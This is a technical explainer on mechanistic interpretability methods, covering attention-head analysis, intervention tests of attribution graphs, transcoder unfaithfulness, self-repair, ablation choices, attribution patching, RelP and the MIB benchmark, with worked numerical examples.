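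One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was already known to help measure the width of a line of text by attending from one newline to the previous one. HeadVis showed two unrelated behaviors. The head also attends between the pieces of long words split by the tokenizer, and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". QK attributions for the years looked simple, pairing a feature for "1" with a feature for the last three digits. But when Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a cut-off the attributions had not revealed.

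An answer-selection head from the multiple-choice work turned out to have a broader role. None of the texts that activated it most contained a multiple-choice question. It also worked on sentiment labels and dialogue, where it seems to find content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. The researchers think this may be one general behavior, but they have checked only a handful of examples and can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

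A third head was only partly understood. It was tested on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, one of them wrongly. In 98 percent of these sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. On ordinary text the head was much harder to interpret. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the weight to 0.08. An earlier head had attended from the "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia features onto the "a", and the later head responded to those features. A raw attention map, which takes far fewer computing resources to record, would have shown only a strong link between "Ivory" and "a".

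## Testing a graph by changing the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so any conclusion drawn from it about the original model is a hypothesis. The two models match on the prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that they work the same way. Lindsey and colleagues recommend testing the hypothesis with interventions. If the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, researchers can change A in the original model and check whether B also changes.

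When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows a "Texas" feature contributing to the answer "Austin". When researchers replace that feature with a California feature, the original model answers "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this test is partly independent of the transcoder, because the features come from the transcoder but the answer comes from the original model. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, the model would probably not have given the predicted answer.

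### Constrained and iterative patching

A researcher can suppress a feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) by subtracting its decoder vector at every layer it writes to while the model runs, but this can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose a feature at layer 1 writes one unit to layer 2 and one unit to layer 3, but the original layer-3 MLP produces its unit only because it reads the one from layer 2. Subtracting the unit at layer 2 stops the layer-3 MLP from producing its own, so subtracting another unit at layer 3 gives −1 instead of the correct value of 0. Over many layers, the error can become large.

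Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*, which changes a feature only within a chosen range of layers:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save the MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Multiply the feature's activation by a chosen factor, such as 0 or −1, and calculate how this changes what the feature writes to each layer in the range.
3. Add these changes to the saved MLP outputs.
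4. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at their new values and the attention patterns fixed at their old ones. MLPs after the range run normally.
5. Compare later features and the logits with those from the first run.

In the example above, the outputs at layers 2 and 3 now each fall by exactly one unit, but nothing inside the range can respond to the change. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a feature at layer 3 may receive less input, but the fixed outputs at layers 4 and 5 overwrite some or all of the effect. A range covering every layer would fix all the MLP outputs and leave little to test.

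The choice of range therefore affects the result. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features contribute to "DAG" mostly through features at layer 13 or later. Ameisen and colleagues reasoned that suppressing the "Analytics" features should have the most effect when the range ends before layer 13, because a longer range would prevent the later features from responding.

*Iterative patching* lets features inside the range respond to the change. After changing a feature, researchers use the transcoder to recalculate the features at each later layer in turn, then put the resulting residual stream back into the model at the end of the range. This includes knock-on effects, but the transcoder calculates them instead of the model, and its errors build up each time it encodes and decodes the stream. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it limits indirect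 effects.

### Why direct edges nearly always pass

A test of a direct edge is almost certain to succeed because it largely repeats the calculation that produced the edge. The edge from A to B measures how A's decoder vectors affect B's encoder when attention is fixed. Constrained patching changes the same decoder vectors in the residual stream, keeps attention fixed and reads B with the same encoder. Ameisen and colleagues say that agreement is guaranteed if the patching range ends at the layer where B reads.

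Indirect effects are more informative than direct ones. Suppose the graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. When a researcher suppresses A, B is almost certain to fall. Whether C also falls and the word becomes less likely depends on how the original model's MLPs respond to the change, and the graph could be wrong about that.

According to its graph for "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate magnitude. Suppressing the features for the 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the magnitude paths mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the right tens digit but giving the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. These results therefore support the separation between the last-digit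 and magnitude paths better than they support any exact explanation of the wrong digits.

These tests can't reveal mistakes about attention, because they fix the same attention patterns as the graph. The acronym tests also favoured the graph because, for each group of features, the researchers used the range that reduced the logit most.

### Pushing features beyond zero

Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little to be useful. Ameisen and colleagues usually multiplied activations by −1, which reverses the feature's contribution, and sometimes used a larger negative factor. In the acronym graph, multiplying the "say _A" group by −1 had only a minor effect on the logit, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. The group contains one feature, compared with six for "say D_", and affects the logit through another group. To switch on a feature that was inactive on the prompt,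 the researchers often had to set its activation well above its usual level.

They suspect that their interventions capture each mechanism only partly. The limited range omits some of what a feature writes, and other features or error nodes may carry the same information. Pushing a feature below zero compensates for this, but it may also put the model in a state that ordinary text would never produce. A change in the output at −5 is therefore evidence that a feature can affect the output in the expected direction, but poor evidence of how much it contributed in the original run.

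### How well graphs predict ablations

Case studies usually test a few connections that researchers already find interesting. For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They compared these effects with three predictors: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the logit, and its influence, which adds up all paths to the output. Influence correlated most strongly with the ablation effects, followed by the direct edge and then activation. This supports using influence to decide which nodes to keep when pruning.

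They then tested pairs of features, also on 20 prompts. They ablated each source feature from its own layer through two layers later and recorded the proportional change in every downstream feature. The Spearman correlation between influence and the size of the change was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two ranked all pairs in the same order. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had high influence and no ablation effect, or the reverse.

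The score of 0.72 is encouraging but easy to overrate. Influence has no sign, so the test did not check whether a source raised or lowered its target. The test also included pairs joined by direct edges, which probably improved the score because such edges nearly always pass.

Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test on an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell], using per-layer transcoders (PLTs). They ablated sources in the unmodified model because ablating them in the local replacement model would not show where the two models differ. The agreement was comparable to Anthropic's, but the 86 target nodes came from their own case studies, not an independent sample.

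A stricter test makes the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compares the resulting shifts in activations at each later layer. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test with changes along random directions, changes along the directions that features read, and changes to earlier features, which are probably the most realistic of the three. They kept attention fixed in both models.

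One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, where 0 is a perfect match. After that, their directions diverged gradually, but the researchers call the errors in size catastrophic, especially with larger CLTs. They suspect that the fixed normalization denominators are partly responsible, since the original model's denominators change with the stream.

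One likely reason so many case studies succeeded despite the large divergence between the models is that their tests were less demanding. Researchers typically changed several features at once, chose the layer with the largest effect, and checked whether later features moved in the right direction. In principle, a graph implies a specific effect for every feature at every layer. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate at "a very coarse level", with much worse predictions many layers downstream.

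### Transcoders that memorize

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example of a transcoder that matches a network's outputs by the wrong mechanism. The original network calculates the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so one neuron handles positive values and the other handles negative ones. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these units. Olah then repeated one data point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder now learned a feature that recognised that point and produced the whole answer at once, which no unit in the original network does.

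This happens because the sparsity penalty favors the memorized answer, which needs only one active feature for the repeated point, while the correct mechanism needs three. In Olah's experiments, memorization depended on the product of how often the point appeared and how strongly training penalized active features.

Adding a penalty for mismatched Jacobians (different responses to small input changes) removed the memorizing feature, but some of the remaining features were still slightly wrong. Olah warns that perfect matching may be undesirable in a real model, because superposition adds small responses to the Jacobian that a transcoder should not reproduce. He calls the note preliminary, and its networks are far simpler than language models.

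### Deep computations rewritten as shallow ones

A CLT has more room to change the mechanism, because its early features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a hand-built network with four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either true or false. The network computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

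XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP layer computes whether the inputs in each pair differ, and the second combines the results. Without the second layer, the network can't produce the final answer.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table, recognising combinations of inputs and writing the final answer straight to the second layer's output. The attribution graph would show two separate one-step computations instead of the real two-step one. A PLT could not take this shortcut because its first-layer features can't write to the second layer.

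The usual sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, half the total of 4 from adding the lengths separately. The penalty also uses a tanh function, which levels off for large inputs, so a strongly active feature can write to more layers with almost no increase in the penalty. Activating a new feature at a later layer increases the penalty more, even when the original model performs a new step there.

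Preliminary evidence suggests the same tendency in real models. In a CLT trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while PLTs trained in a similar way had roughly equal numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all of the CLT features' direct contributions to the top logit came from the first two layers. A faithful CLT would also show some shift towards early layers, because it is meant to merge features that repeat from layer to layer, so these results alone can't show whether the CLTs are merging features harmlessly or skipping steps.

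Gemma 2 2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The PLT graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no such features in the CLT graph, which made the answer look like pure memorization. The interventions suggest that the verb features matter, but nobody knows the model's full mechanism, so the PLT graph could also be wrong.

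Goodfire compared its CLT's features with a partly known mechanism in GPT-2 small, in which certain MLP neurons help complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" by promoting later years and suppressing earlier ones. The CLT had relevant features, but some were much narrower than the neurons. One contributed only when the starting year ended in 11, like an entry in a lookup table. However, Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt, and combining several might have given a cleaner result.

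The chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that appears only in the PLT graph may be another computation that the CLT skips. Ameisen and colleagues consider it possible that the original model contains this chain. If it does, the CLT has misrepresented the model's computation.

They defend CLTs partly on the practical grounds that shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to break. The intervention tests don't clearly favour PLTs either. Cosine similarities were broadly the same for both designs. PLTs had smaller squared errors one layer after a change, but the errors of the largest PLTs then grew slightly faster. These averages count against the idea that CLTs are much less faithful overall, but a skipped step on a particular prompt could easily go unnoticed in them. Where the order of the steps matters, it makes sense to compute both graphs and test any step that only one of them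 shows.

### Self-repair

A correct graph can seem to fail a test because of self-repair, in which other components compensate for the ablated ones, as the backup heads do in the Mary-and-John circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logit for "Mary" normally exceeds the logit for "John" by 2.57. Ablating the three main name mover heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

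To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each head with the main heads in place and again after removing them. The heads whose effect grows most are the most likely to be backups. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by this increase scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The method requires knowing the main heads in advance and running the model two more times for each candidate.

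It is less clear that backups were ever idle. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many were already working against the main components before the ablation. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured how much other units contributed to the right answer. A unit's contribution followed an approximately straight line:

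$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the main neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when their signal is reversed. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly unit $r$ depends on that signal. If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, the unit contributes −1 in the normal run and +1 when the signal is gone. Researchers running an ablation study would measure a rise of 2 and might interpret it as repair, even though $\text{own}_r$ and $\gamma_r$ stayed the same.

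Of 81 units that the main neurons could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. If backups had switched on only after serious damage, their contributions should have stayed flat and then jumped. The finding also fits *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), which reports that, even without ablation, layers correct earlier ones several times on nearly every token.

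This matters for tracing because an attribution graph can include a unit that opposes the answer but has no node for an inactive one. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, more of the compensation should be visible in advance as negative contributions. Their evidence comes mainly from one task, and from units chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. In the Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line. Some backups may still be inactive until the model is changed.

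### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Researchers often score a circuit by keeping it intact and ablating everything else. This is circuit faithfulness, which, unlike mechanistic faithfulness, measures whether the circuit is enough to produce the behavior. In the version that Arora and colleagues use, the score for a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ is

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

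where $m$ is a measure of performance, such as a logit difference, and $\emptyset$ means that everything has been ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. Suppose the full model scores 4 and the circuit alone scores 3. If ablating everything gives 0, faithfulness is 0.75. If a different ablation gives 2, faithfulness falls to 0.5, even if the circuit alone still scores 3.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly insignificant changes in ablation method could greatly change the scores. They argue that the method determines what task the circuit must perform. When activations are patched in from the Louvre prompt, the circuit only has to supply what distinguishes the Colosseum from the Louvre, but after zero ablation it must also supply what the prompts share.

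Zero can also be an unusual value for a neuron. If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, the difference of 2 carries the information. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement pushes it far past the value for "false", and doing so on the false statement exaggerates the signal the ablation was supposed to remove. Ahmad and colleagues show that mean ablation is close to neutral on average but can be far off for individual prompts, and that the result of replacing an activation with one from another prompt depends on which prompt the researcher draws. Zero is a more natural choice for a transcoder feature, which is inactive on most tokens, but multiplying the feature's activation by −1 or −5 loses that advantage.

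Recent studies still find that results differ by method. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In one model, keeping only one set of attention heads preserved accuracy well, yet removing that set did much less damage than removing the main circuit. A high score can evidently come from redundancy, or from ablating heads outside the set that had been interfering. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching, but the circuits were less complete and less satisfying than those found with mean ablation.

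Some researchers now test circuits with more than one method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reran its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compared removal with patching in both directions. Two methods are a sensible minimum, since a circuit that passes under only one may have passed because of the type of ablation used.

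## Estimating interventions with gradients

Patching gives direct causal evidence, but each unit requires a separate run. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, so patching every neuron at a single token position takes 458,752 runs, or almost 13 hours at ten runs a second. A 20-token prompt has about 9.2 million combinations of neuron and position, and researchers usually want averages over many prompts. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches for a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass.

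### A first-order estimate

Suppose a researcher wants to patch activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". Let $m$ be the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris", $a$ a unit's activation in the Colosseum run, and $a'$ its activation in the Louvre run. A Taylor expansion around $a$ gives the result of the patch:

$$m(a') = m(a) + (a' - a)^\top \nabla_a m + \text{terms in higher powers of } (a' - a)$$

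Attribution patching drops the higher terms, which leaves

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)^\top \nabla_a m$$

The estimate is the change in activation times the gradient. If a neuron's activation is 2 in the Colosseum run and 5 in the Louvre run, and the gradient is −0.4, the estimated effect is 3 × −0.4 = −1.2. The full procedure is short:

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
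2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and save those too.
3. Run backpropagation from $m$ in the Colosseum run.
4. For each unit, multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient.

Step 3 gives the gradients for all units at once. This is useful for large models, which can have billions of units to test, according to *AtP* (2024). *AtP* credits the method's name to Neel Nanda.

The choice of $m$ matters more here than in ordinary patching. Some researchers measure a patch's effect by how far it moves the model's output probabilities from their original values. Before the patch, this distance is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every unit scores zero. Using a logit difference as $m$ avoids this problem.

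### From nodes to edges

The same estimate works for connections. ACDC, the automated search from 2023, patched edges one at a time. Later that year, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores all edges at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(\mathbf{z}'_u - \mathbf{z}_u)^\top \nabla_v m$$

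where $\mathbf{z}_u$ and $\mathbf{z}'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ in the two runs and $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient at the input of $v$. The residual stream carries the output of $u$ to $v$ unchanged, so this estimates what would happen if only $v$ received the new version. An attention head has separate edges for its queries, keys and values. To get a circuit, researchers rank the edges by the size of their scores and keep the top ones.

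EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, though its estimates were rough. In a small model that completes Python documentation, its scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice as large. Scores with such errors can still produce a useful ranking if the important edges stay near the top. The hand-found circuits were themselves imperfect, so the comparison provides only limited evidence.

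Early versions of EAP also summed an edge's scores over all token positions. If an edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, the total is zero and the edge drops out of the circuit. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured the effect on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Summing signed scores instead of absolute ones changed 17.1 percent of the top 1 percent of edges, compared with 3.9 percent when they repeated the same calculation on different data. Their version scores each position separately. For an edge that crosses positions, it swaps one query, key or value vector, recalculates the head's output exactly, and uses the gradient only from there on. On a year-completion task, it needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness.

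### When the slope is misleading

A gradient describes the model's response to a tiny change, but a patch can be large, so a gradient-based estimate can be wrong. Suppose the output is $\max(0, a - 1)$ and the patch moves $a$ from 0 to 3. The true effect is an increase of 2, but the gradient at $a = 0$ is 0, so the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0. If the patch instead moves $a$ from 3 to 0, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is −3, but the true effect is −2.

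Attention has flat regions too. When a head gives a token almost no weight, a small change in the token's score barely alters the output, even if a larger change would redirect the head completely. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 4.6 for a weight of 1 percent.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017 for attributing outputs to inputs, deals with flat regions by averaging the gradient along the path from $a$ to $a'$:

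$$(a' - a) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a + t(a' - a)} dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest. The average gradient is 2/3, and multiplying it by the length of the path, 3, gives the true effect of 2. In practice, researchers compute the gradient at a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points, from 0.3 to 3.0, seven of the gradients are 1 and the estimate is 2.1. With five points, the estimate is 2.4.

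Each point adds at least one pass, and the total depends on what changes along the path. There are two common choices. EAP-IG-inputs moves the token embeddings gradually from one prompt to the other and reads the gradients everywhere, so five points take five passes. EAP-IG-activations moves the activations themselves, one layer at a time, so five points take about 160 passes in a 32-layer model. The 2017 method guarantees that the inputs' scores add up to the change in output, but Arora and colleagues note that this may not hold for versions adapted to internal units. For example, EAP-IG-inputs averages a unit's gradients and then multiplies by the unit's total change, which is accurate only if the unit changes at a fairly steady rate along the path.

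Other methods keep the gradient estimate and correct it. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term, while *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a few real patches.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) changes the gradient instead of averaging it. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a network's output back through the layers and divides it among their inputs. The forward pass stays the same. In the backward pass, RelP treats parts of the nonlinear steps as constants:

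| Step in the model | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Hold the denominator constant |
| Attention | Hold the attention pattern constant |
| Activation function | Write it as input × gate, and hold the gate constant |
| Product of two computed values | Halve the gradient |

The normalization rule fixes a serious problem with ordinary gradients. If every number in the residual stream doubles, the denominator doubles too, and the normalized stream stays the same. Multiplying each number in the stream by its ordinary gradient and adding the results therefore gives about zero, however much the model depends on what the stream contains. The rule prevents this cancellation by holding the denominator constant.

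SiLU, which many current models use, illustrates the rule for activation functions. It multiplies its input $x$ by a gate $\sigma(x)$ that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. SiLU's output is lowest at about $x = -1.28$, where it equals −0.28 and the slope is zero. The ordinary gradient therefore gives an estimated effect of zero, but setting the input to zero would raise the output by 0.28. RelP replaces the slope with the gate's value, 0.22, which gives the correct contribution, −1.28 × 0.22 ≈ −0.28.

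RelP still fails in some flat regions. In the $\max(0, a - 1)$ example, the gate is closed at $a = 0$, so RelP also estimates 0. Because it uses values from a single run, its estimate doesn't account for a unit that would switch on later along the path.

### Why RelP halves the gradient at products

In Llama's MLP layers, each neuron takes two weighted sums of the stream, $g$ and $u$. It applies SiLU to $g$ and multiplies the result by $u$. With the gate held constant at $s = \sigma(g)$, the activation is

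$$h = s\, g\, u$$

The gradient is $su$ for $g$ and $sg$ for $u$. Multiplying each sum by its gradient and adding the results gives

$$g\,(su) + u\,(sg) = 2h$$

The ordinary product rule therefore counts the activation twice. Halving the gradient brings the total back to $h$.

Suppose the neuron receives all its input from two sources, A and B, with $g = 2$ and $u = 3$. The gate is $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. The gradients are 2.64 for $g$ and 1.76 for $u$:

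| Source | Adds to $g$ | Adds to $u$ | Contribution without halving | With halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.72 | 2.86 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.84 | 2.42 |
| Total | 2.0 | 3.0 | 10.56 | 5.28 |

Halving makes the two contributions add up to the activation. Otherwise, a path's contribution would double at every gated MLP, so a path through ten of them would count 1,024 times. Arora and colleagues prove that the half rule preserves the total from layer to layer when the scores compare each activation with zero.

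A method can preserve the total and still mispredict interventions. If A supplied all of $g$ and B all of $u$, RelP would give each a contribution of 2.64, but removing either one would turn the neuron off and remove the full 5.28. Since the two effects add up to 10.56, no method that divides 5.28 between the sources can match both. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that dividing by two is too coarse for components that feed one factor more than the other, though it improved the paper's results on average.

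### How closely RelP matches real patching

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts in which the two names swap roles. They patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of eight models with up to 7 billion parameters, then compared the true effects with the estimates from attribution patching and RelP. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better in the other models, particularly on MLP outputs and the residual stream.

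The gains were smaller for attention outputs, possibly because RelP holds attention patterns constant. It therefore misses the effect of components such as the S-inhibition heads, which change where later heads attend. Ordinary attribution patching includes such effects, though only to first order.

The researchers also used RelP to find circuits of sparse autoencoder features for subject–verb agreement in a model with 70 million parameters. The circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and finding them took a fraction of the computation. All of these tests used short, templated prompts and a single predicted token, so they give little evidence of how well RelP works on longer text.

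Researchers have since applied RelP to individual neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) scores every MLP neuron this way but calls the method a "hypothesis generator", which seems right for any gradient estimate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes its gradients from the altered prompt instead of the original, which can change the result, as the $\max(0, a - 1)$ example shows.

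### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

New methods used to come with their own tests, which made them hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colors, and school science questions. It includes only the model-task pairs where the model does well enough for its mechanism to be worth studying.

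A method submits a score for every edge between components, which are mostly whole attention heads and MLP layers. The benchmark then builds circuits of different sizes from the top-scoring edges, starting with 0.1 percent of the model. It replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt and calculates the circuit's faithfulness, using the logit difference to measure performance. Two measures combine the results, where $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the edges:

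$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) measures how strongly a circuit performs the task, and higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, and 0 is best. A circuit can score well on CPR but poorly on CMD if it outperforms the model by leaving out components that work against the right answer. For example, if faithfulness were 1.5 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5. CMD is the more relevant measure for explaining what a model does, including its mistakes.

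The table gives average CPR over 11 combinations of model and task, from Edin and colleagues, and average CMD over five tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, from Arora and colleagues:

| Method | Backward passes per prompt pair | CPR | CMD (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | none | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 1 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-activations | about 5 per layer | 1.30 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 5 | 1.56 | 0.10 |
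| RelP | 1 or more | not reported | 0.08 |
| GIM | 1 | 2.13 | not reported |

RelP's average CMD on the benchmark only ties with plain EAP's, although Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best attribution method there. RelP had or tied for the best score on three of the five tasks. The researchers tried it inside both EAP and EAP-IG-inputs and reported the better version, so the result may have taken more than one pass. RelP's large advantage on MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large evidently doesn't carry over to ranking edges between large components.

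The benchmark doesn't directly measure how well a method estimates patching. Exact patching of every edge, which has no estimation error, was best on Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 small. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, it did worse than EAP on the same task, with a CMD of 0.49 compared with 0.15. Mueller and colleagues had used fewer examples for exact patching because it was slow. They also point out that it tests one edge at a time, whereas the benchmark removes many together. The benchmark also gives little weight to the small circuits that a person might hope to understand. Its integrals run evenly over circuit size, so circuits with up to 10 percent of the edges make up only a tenth of the range.

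GIM (gradient interaction modifications), by Edin and colleagues, has the highest average CPR in the table because it estimates joint effects. When a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information, lowering either token's attention score shifts attention to the other and leaves the head's output unchanged, so both gradients are near zero. GIM flattens the attention pattern during the backward pass, so the gradients estimate the effect of lowering both scores. Like RelP, it holds normalization constant and halves gradients at products, but it lets gradients flow through the attention pattern. On CMD, GIM was only about as good as integrated gradients.

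Combining methods also helps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged three versions of EAP with a slower method that learns which edges to remove, and raised CPR on Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. Plain EAP was the state of the art in 2023 but is now mainly a baseline for methods like these.

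### What an attribution graph adds

Gradient scores need no trained transcoders and leave no reconstruction errors, but they explain less than an attribution graph. Their units are often hard to interpret. A high score for an MLP layer shows that the layer matters but doesn't show which of its thousands of neurons were involved or what they represent. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes graphs built from learned features as often easier to interpret than raw activations. Researchers can compute gradient scores for such features or for single neurons, but the scores still don't show how the units combined.

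An EAP score also measures something different from an edge weight in an attribution graph. In the small graph from earlier, the edge from feature A to feature B has a weight of 1.0, which is A's contribution to B's input. EAP, comparing A's activation with zero, would give the same edge a score of 2.0, which is its effect on the logit. The scores of the edges into B therefore don't add up to B's input, and a researcher can't use them directly to explain why B was active.

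Attribution patching also needs a second, contrasting prompt, and *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that different choices for the same task can produce different circuits. Its method needs no contrasting prompt because it looks for gradient directions shared by paraphrases of a prompt, and on 12 tasks in two small models it did about as well as EAP or better. Arora and colleagues use a simpler solution, an unpaired version of RelP that multiplies each activation by its gradient, which in effect compares the activation with zero. The edges of an attribution graph are calculated from a single prompt in the same way.

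RelP and attribution graphs have more in common than that, since both linearize most of the model identically:

| Step | Attribution patching | RelP | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | ordinary gradient | constant denominator | constant denominator |
| Attention pattern | ordinary gradient | constant | constant |
| MLP layers | ordinary gradient | constant gates, halved products | transcoder features, with gradients stopped at the MLPs |

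The difference is that RelP lets the gradient continue through the MLP layers, so a unit's score includes its effects through later neurons. To get direct edges between neurons, Arora and colleagues stopped the gradient at the MLPs in between, as in an attribution graph. A separate backward pass from each neuron can then split that neuron's input among earlier units. This gives the additive account that EAP lacks, but it takes one pass per target, which removes much of the saving in computation.

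## How far gradient estimates err, and how to correct them

Attribution patching treats the model's response to a patch as a straight line, so its error depends on how much the response bends between the original activation $a$ and the patched one, $a + \delta$. *When Attribution Patching Lies* splits the true effect into three parts:

$$m(a+\delta) - m(a) = \underbrace{\nabla_a m \cdot \delta}_{\text{gradient estimate}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta}_{\text{curvature term}} + \underbrace{\Phi(\delta)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

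The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The remainder is everything not included in the first two parts.

Suppose the output is $a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at $a = 1$ is 2, so the gradient estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2, so the curvature term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. Adding the curvature term to the gradient estimate gives exactly 8, because the gradient of $a^2$ changes at a constant rate.

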